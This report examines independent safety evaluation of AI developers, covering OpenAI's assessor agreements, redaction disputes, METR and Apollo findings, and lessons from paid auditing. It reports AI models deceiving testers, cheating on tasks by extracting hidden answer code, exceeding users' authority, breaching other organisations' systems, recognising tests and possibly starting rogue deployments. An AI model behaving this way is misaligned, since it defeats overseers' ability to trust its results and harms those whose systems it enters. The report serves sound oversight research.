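OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from late September that includes independent assessments of safety controls, as ITPro reports. Mowshowitz pointed out that the announcement did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. He welcomed the agreements but thought OpenAI seemed to be retreating.

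Two of the assessors have made many of their terms public. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week project on OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the limits on Apollo's four-month project. The table compares these terms with the letter's conditions.

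| Subject | The September letter | OpenAI's November agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior staff who do similar work, except for sensitive data belonging to outsiders | Transluce gets a handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents. Apollo gets code, data, training results and checkpoints relevant to four agreed claims |
| Choice of evaluator staff | No specific condition | OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
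| Conversations with employees | Candid and one-to-one, with relevant staff | Apollo can speak to staff whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others |
| Payment | No payment that depends on the findings | Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Redaction | For a limited time, to protect listed critical interests | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
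| Unreleased models | No exemption from publication | Transluce can test at least one, but cannot publish results about models that remain internal |
| Escalation | Prompt, unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce goes to its OpenAI contact first, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can approach the committee directly if that fails |

The agreements come closest to the letter on payment and openness about their terms, and fall furthest short of it on access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions, so an unreasonable refusal would at least embarrass OpenAI.

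METR's agreement gives it more freedom within a narrower area. It will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, and will choose what to look for. It can sample the run's checkpoints and read training transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed in October, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. METR had wanted employee-level access to code and computing systems, including the code that trains the models.

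Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". She added that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking important safety claims.

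Ahmad's argument works if everyone already knows which claims need checking. For example, Apollo can test whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards without reading messages about the office or the next product launch. The argument works less well for problems that an outsider would hear about only in casual conversation or on Slack.

The rule on conversations may also keep warnings from reaching Apollo. If an employee whom OpenAI has not authorised approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This protects trade secrets from careless talk, but an employee who wants to report a problem without her managers finding out cannot safely take it to Apollo. After the dismissals in October, few employees are likely to take that risk.

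Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, wrote after the November announcement that embedded auditing would fail if auditors were "hired to do a specific job" instead of given the same access as employees. He has an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but Transluce's description of its access supports his factual claims.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates the terms of the next assessment.

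### The dispute over editorial control

The September letter calls for "full editorial control", meaning the evaluator decides what its report says. Transluce says it has editorial control, subject to important restrictions on non-public information and unreleased models. Both sides can therefore say they support editorial control while disagreeing about how much a developer may remove.

The clearest example so far comes from Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic let METR interview staff and see data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR published its report on 5 November, concluding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

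Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint by uncutnews.ch, includes METR's statement on how the company used this right. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this removal, and the report has a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

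This gave METR firmer rights over its conclusions than it had in June, when OpenAI could legally have blocked some of them. Readers still could not check the reasoning, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. The redactions also limited how precisely it could describe its estimates, and its own team had some disagreements, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Such disagreements make redaction a bigger problem. A trustworthy summary might have been enough if the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, but METR said that much of the missing evidence could support several interpretations.

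Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He also said METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

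His second reason is specific to AI. An airline that publishes the cause of a crash makes other airlines safer, but a developer that publishes how it improved its models may help rivals build dangerous models sooner. Security can also justify redaction, because a full account of how an evaluator fooled a company's monitors would help others do the same. METR itself has said it is reasonable for developers to check reports for sensitive material.

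These reasons cover only part of what developers can remove. "Non-public information" includes trade secrets, but also an embarrassing email or the number of times managers overruled a safety team. The letter would let a company redact trade secrets but, in most cases, not the other two. Apollo's agreement rules out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. That helps prevent crude censorship, but an unfavourable finding about a training method will usually contain confidential details of the method, so OpenAI could want to redact it both to protect those details and because it is unfavourable.

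In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow its progress. METR reported finding no significant obstacles over the next 12 months, though it was not confident about this. A reader who doubts that conclusion would most want to see the removed analysis. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and investors might well welcome news that its models were improving quickly, so this case does not show how Anthropic would treat a finding that threatened its share price.

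One partial solution is to give the full report to a group that can object to redactions. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so its members can see what the company removed and object. But they sit on the board of OpenAI's own foundation, and Transluce's published terms don't require them to tell anyone else.

The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is harder to defend than the protection of trade secrets. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express notes that METR's report on Anthropic discussed several such models under codenames. Including them raised the estimated speedup to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with an earlier model. Under Transluce's terms, METR would have had to leave them out. The model behind about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack was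 also internal, and OpenAI never intended to release it. If Transluce found similar behaviour in a model like that, it could tell the committee but not Hugging Face.

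## Do outside evaluators find what company teams miss?

Outside evaluators sometimes catch problems that a developer's own staff missed. In some of the best-known disagreements, though, the company already knew about the problem, or the two sides had run the same model under different conditions. Differences in method and access explain more of these disagreements than independence does.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

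In 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for scheming. It found that the model used strategic deception more than any leading model it had studied before, and sometimes kept up the deception when testers asked follow-up questions. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its own safety tests.

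According to the system card, Anthropic's staff had already seen much the same behaviour in the version Apollo tested, which was far too willing to follow malicious instructions. They changed the training, and their own tests suggested the released model was roughly in line with others on the market. Apollo had therefore confirmed a serious problem rather than discovered one the company had missed. People who say Apollo advised against releasing Claude Opus 4 leave out that customers never got the version it tested.

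Anthropic was confident that it understood the problem and did not ask Apollo for a formal assessment of any later version. Both organisations had evidence that the early version was deceptive, but only Anthropic, which was selling the model, had evidence that the problem had been fixed.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize is a foundation that publishes tests of machine reasoning. In its ARC-AGI-3 test, a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that the model "saturates" the test, with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, gives that score and another of 62.7%.

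Both scores are correct. ARC Prize ran the same model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model and controls what it remembers. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model keeps the notes it writes but loses the rest of its reasoning between moves. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve that reasoning and condense long conversations.

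| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter raised Astra's score by 35.9 percentage points at maximum effort and by 45.1 at high effort. Astra scored higher using the adapter with no reasoning effort than using the standard harness with maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

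Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score, unlike Astra's, came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the same comparison. The apparent gain was 92.1 points, but with the standard harness for both models it was 54.9. The change of setup accounts for the other 37.2 points, or about 40% of the apparent gain.

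Sol would have gained from a better setup too. In July, OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

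OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, but it was right that the old setup differed from how people use its models. ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, both retain reasoning and condense long conversations. ARC Prize wanted to compare companies under identical conditions, and thinks a future model with human-level general intelligence should manage without special help. Someone choosing between two companies' models might reasonably prefer the standard score.

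The higher score matters more for deciding whether a model is safe to release, because any developer, including one who wants to misuse the model, can switch on the features that the adapter uses. A safety evaluator who tried only the standard harness would have underestimated what Astra could do. That error would have come from the choice of method rather than limited access, since ARC Prize was able to run both versions itself and now reports both scores.

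ARC Prize also admits that, before launching the test, it wrongly predicted that models would need more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

Some outside checks need no access at all. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was Astra's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up), which went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points between runs. That may well be true, but two Stanford researchers found that the system card didn't give the number of questions in the hallucination test, so outsiders couldn't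 work out how much variation to expect.

### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. Sol cheated on METR's standard set of software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

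METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. When METR excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

An invented example shows how the scoring rule can have so much influence. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person a day. It solves two honestly, fails four and cheats on four. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 33% if the evaluator excludes the four cheating attempts. The model's time horizon is longer than a day if cheating counts as success, and shorter under the other two rules.

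None of the rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the work honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Throwing out such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust, but it still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been wrong, METR and OpenAI would probably have made the same mistake. Readers who took METR's conclusion as a separate check on OpenAI's figures would have counted some of the same evidence twice.

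In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Outside evaluators who set out to measure cheating get different results. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built a test called CheatBench, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11% of the time. The next best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found a rate of 4.1% for the same Claude model and 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

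OpenAI has its own test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its users authorised. The company reported that GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol without its usual safeguards. Gray Swan's low figure does not confirm the GPT-6 Astra result, because it is for a later model and a different kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI's own staff later found that GPT-6.1 Astra, which came between those two models, exceeded its authority often enough for the company to cancel its release.

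### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Some outside evaluators check a company's reasoning as well as its models. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it explains how likely it thinks its models are to cause a catastrophe, and why. METR has reviewed several of these reports and has generally agreed with Anthropic about the size of the risk, but has objected to the evidence Anthropic gives for its conclusion.

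The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a trial run. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers and METR reviewed the report, and METR agreed with its assessment of the risk.

METR (2026) was more critical of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6. It wrote in March that Anthropic's tests might not be sensitive enough, because the model might recognise them as tests. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught, and suspected there was more like it. The outside evaluator had clearly noticed something the company's assessment missed, although nothing serious enough to change METR's overall view.

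Anthropic may have taken the criticism seriously. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, the company lists among the limitations the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes. Its staff could also have thought of this themselves, since researchers had worried about it for years.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of people who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude, and it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence.

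A careful colleague could have found the miscounted answer, so METR's independence was not essential there. It may have mattered more for the wider criticism. People who already believe their employer's model is safe can easily accept a thin survey that agrees with them, while an outsider has less reason to.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. This agreement is more reassuring than if METR had simply accepted Anthropic's argument, because the two organisations had partly different reasons for their conclusion.

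But in both reviews, METR relied on what had happened since the model's release. In March, it said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, evidence that no one has when deciding whether to release a model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a lighter review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, without separate access to its records. They could find weak arguments but had little chance of finding a fact that Anthropic had left out. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methods but affirmed that the risk was low.

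### Has AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

METR had much better access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where its models help it make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made the models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Anthropic said in its August report that it had not reached the threshold, and invited METR to check.

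On 22 September, before METR had finished, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model repeats that AI had not produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and adds that external testing was consistent with this. The testing was fairly modest. METR (2026) had API access to the model for 10 business days and tried it on five tasks, and wrote that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic had crossed any particular threshold. Anthropic's statement was accurate, but the external test gave it little support.

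METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning line.

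Better access probably explains why METR had more to say in November than in September. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial speedup, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. Access can't explain why METR and Anthropic disagreed, because Anthropic's staff could see everything METR saw and more.

Some of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic defines its line, which counts only the speedup that AI causes. METR estimated from test scores that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On a simple reading, AI had therefore added 0.72 to the old rate (80% of 0.9), making progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is short of a doubling. The same calculation for the ends of the interval gives 1.4 and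 2.4. That range includes a doubling, so honest people could disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed its line.

Those figures describe October, but the dispute is about July, and METR judged the earlier models with the advantage of having seen later ones. Anthropic also had reasons to prefer a "no", since crossing its threshold for automated research would create work and might alarm the public. It had changed that threshold since its previous risk report. After Anthropic's redactions, an outsider can't tell from METR's report how much any of this influenced the company's answer.

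### Looking inside several companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A company's own safety team could not have written it, because such teams can't see rivals' unreleased models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the risk report's main conclusion was that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing.

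This is compatible with METR's view that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Agents might start running secretly but be unable to keep it up or do much damage. METR claimed only that this could happen, not that it had. The attack on Hugging Face two months later makes METR's conclusion harder to dismiss, although the scenario was not quite the same.

In a pilot at OpenAI in July and August, researchers from METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company, CNA reports.

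Sometimes the company finds the problem itself while preparing for an outside review. In July, after its staff had searched about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

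METR did not find the fourth incident, so it would not count as an outside discovery in the formula for audit quality. But Anthropic's staff might have taken much longer to notice it if they hadn't had to give their records to someone else. Outside evaluators may often have this effect, and the public will rarely hear about it.

### Companies choose who looks

The number of published disagreements is not a reliable measure of how often company teams miss things. METR lists 15 reports on models it has evaluated since 2023. It worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

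None of those 12 partnerships is with Google or xAI, although Google took part in the Frontier Risk Report and xAI has given METR some access. On CheatBench, Google's Gemini cheated 75% of the time and xAI's Grok 78%. Evaluations might be most useful at companies that have not asked for them.

The reviews of risk reports have the same bias. All five reviews on METR's list of updates are about Anthropic. Anthropic may have received more criticisms than other developers only because it let a critic read more of its work, so counting them doesn't show that it reasons worse.

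The published record could understate how often company teams miss serious problems if careful developers invite more outside evaluation than careless ones. Suppose there are 100 new models, 50 from careful developers and 50 from careless ones. A thorough outside evaluator would find a serious problem that the company had missed in 5 of the careful developers' models and 30 of the careless developers' models, or 35% overall. But careful developers invite evaluators to examine 40 of their models, while careless developers invite them to examine only 10. If the problems are spread evenly within each group, evaluators find them in 4 of the 40 and 6 of the 10, or 20% of the models they examine.

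Published reports can misrepresent how often outside evaluators find problems that company teams missed, because some results may go unpublished. Suppose evaluators find a missed problem in 10 of 50 cases and agree with the company in the other 40. If they publish all 10 disagreements but only 10 of the agreements, because agreement makes dull reading, half of the published reports will describe a missed problem. If developers instead block half of the disagreements and let all the favourable reports through, only 5 of the 45 published reports, or 11%, will describe one. The real rate is 20% in both cases, but readers could not work it out from the reports alone. They would need evaluators to examine models that the developers had not chosen and to publish all their findings.

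## Do auditors paid by their clients report differently?

Pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used to pass many factories that were breaking the law. The factories chose and paid their own auditors. When economists ended both practices at about half the factories in an experiment, the rate of false passes fell by about 80%. This is probably the best evidence from any industry on how a client's money affects an auditor's report. Weaker evidence comes from supplier inspections, credit ratings, drug trials, accounting and aviation.

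### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit to the state pollution regulator. An auditor visits three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and boiler smoke. On paper, the rules barred an audit firm from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify anyone who filed false reports.

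A proper audit of a textile plant, including laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800 at the time), but plants that chose their own auditor paid about 24,000 on average. At that price, many auditors could make money only by skipping some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and had four parts:

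1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

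Late in the second year, the researchers also ordered surprise re-checks at some plants under the old system to compare what auditors had reported with what the plants were emitting.

The legal limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, and 73% were in a narrow band just below it. Re-checks found 59% of these plants over the limit and only 19% in the band. Plants obeying the law as cheaply as possible would not explain the cluster the auditors reported, because the re-checks would have found those plants in the band too.

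Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system wrongly showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The firms had the same skills in both cases, so the terms of the job must have changed their behavior. In DeAngelo's formula for audit quality, letting plants hire their own auditors lowered r, the chance of reporting a problem. It probably also lowered d, the chance of finding one, because an auditor who has already agreed on the result doesn't need to take a sample.

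About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system had a large effect on the average. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

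Only the dirtiest plants cut their pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times the limit.

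Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software that leaves neither auditors nor officials any say in who audits a plant.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Every plant under the new system got random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee and the re-checks together, so the experiment can't show what each would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work without the others. If a central fund pays the fee but plants can still choose their auditor, they will look for a lenient one. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can take the extra money and keep inventing readings.

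The bonus for accuracy may have affected what auditors reported. Reported pollution in the treatment group had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. But all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so something else that changed for them that January could also explain the jump.

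The re-checks also seem to have mattered. Auditors who had recently been re-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system, presumably because they realised their work there might be checked too. Higher income alone probably made little difference, since audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra money throughout but became more honest only where the new rules applied.

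The Gujarat experiment tested a common fund together with random assignment and re-checks, so it is evidence for that package, not proof that AI evaluators need a common fund. The auditors' dishonesty was also unusually crude, since they must have known they were writing down readings they never took. The experiment is much weaker evidence about honest evaluators who give a client the benefit of the doubt.

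### Suppliers, bonds and drugs

No one randomly assigned the fees in the other industries, so researchers have had to compare auditors whose clients may have differed in other ways.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of companies' suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, and also when the same person had audited the factory before. The sample is far larger than the Gujarat study's, but the evidence is weaker because a factory that pays for its own audit may have fewer violations to find, and one that has been audited before may have fixed its problems.

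Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. An agency that gives low ratings may lose business to a more generous rival. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. A difference in methods alone would not obviously produce that pattern, so this is fairly good evidence that the fees affected the ratings.

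In another 2011 study, Griffin and Tang compared how two teams at a single rating agency judged collateralised debt obligations, bundles of loans that played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate than those of the more business-oriented ratings team, and the difference between them predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the knowledge to give better ratings than it sold.

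Drug companies have even more influence over the result, because they often design the trials of their own products. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical research organisation Cochrane, covered 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funders. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

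Results on harm were too uncertain to show a difference (confidence interval 0.64 to 2.93). But TranspariMED (2017), which campaigns for fuller reporting of medical trials, wrote that company studies routinely show less harm.

The 2018 journal version of *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found no difference between company-sponsored drug trials and other trials on most standard checks for bias. The sponsored trials did slightly better on blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who gets the drug. A company can still get a flattering answer from a well-run trial by choosing the question. For example, it might compare its drug with a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the existing treatment.

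Companies may also pay for trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which would produce more favorable results without any bias. Lundh and colleagues think the pattern reflects industry bias that the standard checks can't detect. Their review combines a great deal of evidence that company-sponsored trials report favorable results more often, but it can't show how much of the difference the sponsors caused.

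AI developers have a similar choice of methods. GPT-6 Astra, for example, received two very different scores on ARC Prize's test, and both were correct. If a developer could choose which setup a paid evaluator used, the evaluator could run the test without error and still produce the result the developer wanted.

### Enron and Boeing

Most people who distrust paid auditors think of Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after lowering its previously reported profits by $650 million. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the original accounts. According to Tech Policy Press, Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

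That is a plausible motive, but it was not the only pressure on Andersen. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) point out in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that staff also moved between Andersen and Enron, which would have made the auditors feel that they and Enron were on the same side. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. At least part of the failure was therefore in reporting problems rather than detecting them.

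Andersen also audited WorldCom, which later cut its reported profits by $9 billion, and Waste Management, which had overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years. These cases show how badly an audit can fail, but they don't show how often audits fail, because investigators study the audits of companies that go bankrupt, while thousands of other audits with similar fees attract no attention.

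American regulators tried to restrict consulting by auditors before Enron collapsed. Moore and colleagues report that by 1999, work other than auditing brought in 66% of the major accounting firms' revenue. In June 2000, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a ban on several kinds of consulting for audit clients. The firms lobbied against it and gave more money to political parties, and members of Congress pressed the SEC to back down. The final rules named some services that would compromise an auditor's independence, but otherwise relied mainly on companies to disclose what they paid their auditors.

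After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It made chief executives answerable for their companies' accounts, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. In 2006, the board barred auditors from taking from audit clients any commissions or fees that depend on the result of their work, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

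Moore and colleagues criticise the act for still letting companies pay their own auditors, and for several smaller gaps. For example, the partner in charge of an audit must change every five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm.

Nelson (2006), in *Ameliorating conflicts of interest in auditing*, objected that Bazerman, Moore and colleagues had paid too little attention to how reforms affect clients. He argued that executives who risk prison for false accounts will probably file fewer of them, leaving auditors less to catch. He wanted more research before any further reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, replied that doing nothing was riskier, and that the profession had used arguments like Nelson's to protect its income. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act was only four years old, so neither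 side could know its long-term effects.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises Boeing employees to approve parts of the company's aircraft designs on the agency's behalf. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people. Both times, false sensor readings caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA's oversight system created conflicts of interest that put safety at risk.

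It is hard to tell how much delegation contributed to the crashes. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the one who stood trial. If the FAA lacked important information, its own engineers might have missed the danger even while doing all the checking themselves. The FAA had also delegated work to manufacturers' employees for decades while flying became much safer. The case shows that delegated certification can fail, but offers no comparison with a similar aircraft that government engineers checked alone.

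Governments do not leave aviation safety to private auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine industries and found public bodies heavily involved in aviation safety. The paper describes who does the checking but does not measure how well it works.

### Honest auditors can be biased too

Moore and colleagues think most auditors who favour a client don't realise they are doing it. They call this process "moral seduction". Some auditors do take bribes or knowingly sign false accounts, but Moore and colleagues think these cases are the exception.

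An auditor can end up helping a client hide a problem without ever deciding to be dishonest. One year, as a small favour, the auditor accepts an accounting practice that is barely within the rules. The next year, the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the earlier decision was doubtful. The year after that, the auditor approves something that clearly breaks the rules and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the two are hiding the problem together.

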